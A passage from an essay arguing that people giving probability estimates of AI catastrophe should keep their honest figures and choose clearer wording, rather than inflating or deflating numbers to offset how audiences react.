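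The case for adjusting one's words is that a true statement can still leave the listener with a false belief. If Nadia says 40% and the minister stops listening, he may leave thinking that the risk is zero. King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that full honesty about everything will make a person an outcast, and that some mild rhetorical craft is necessary. He wants speakers to avoid language that onlookers will take for unearned confidence.

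King is right that a speaker shares responsibility for a misreading she could easily have foreseen. Someone who tells a general audience that we are doomed, but means there is a 60% chance of something we could still prevent, can't blame only her listeners when they despair. This is a reason for her to choose clearer words, but not to change her estimate. Before she says 40%, Nadia can describe the danger she fears, give her evidence for it, and mention that many experts give lower figures.

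Adjusting an estimate to offset the audience's reaction also tends to defeat itself. Suppose Ruth knows her listeners halve estimates from people who work on AI safety. She could say 16%, hoping they will settle on her real figure of 8%. Anyone who trusts her completely will then believe 16%, and if the others find out what she did, they will start dividing by four. The philosopher who gave the 5% estimate said he had not tried to keep it low to avoid looking alarmist or to raise it out of caution. He agreed that a cautious planner should pay attention to the higher estimates, but he treated that as separate from what he believed.
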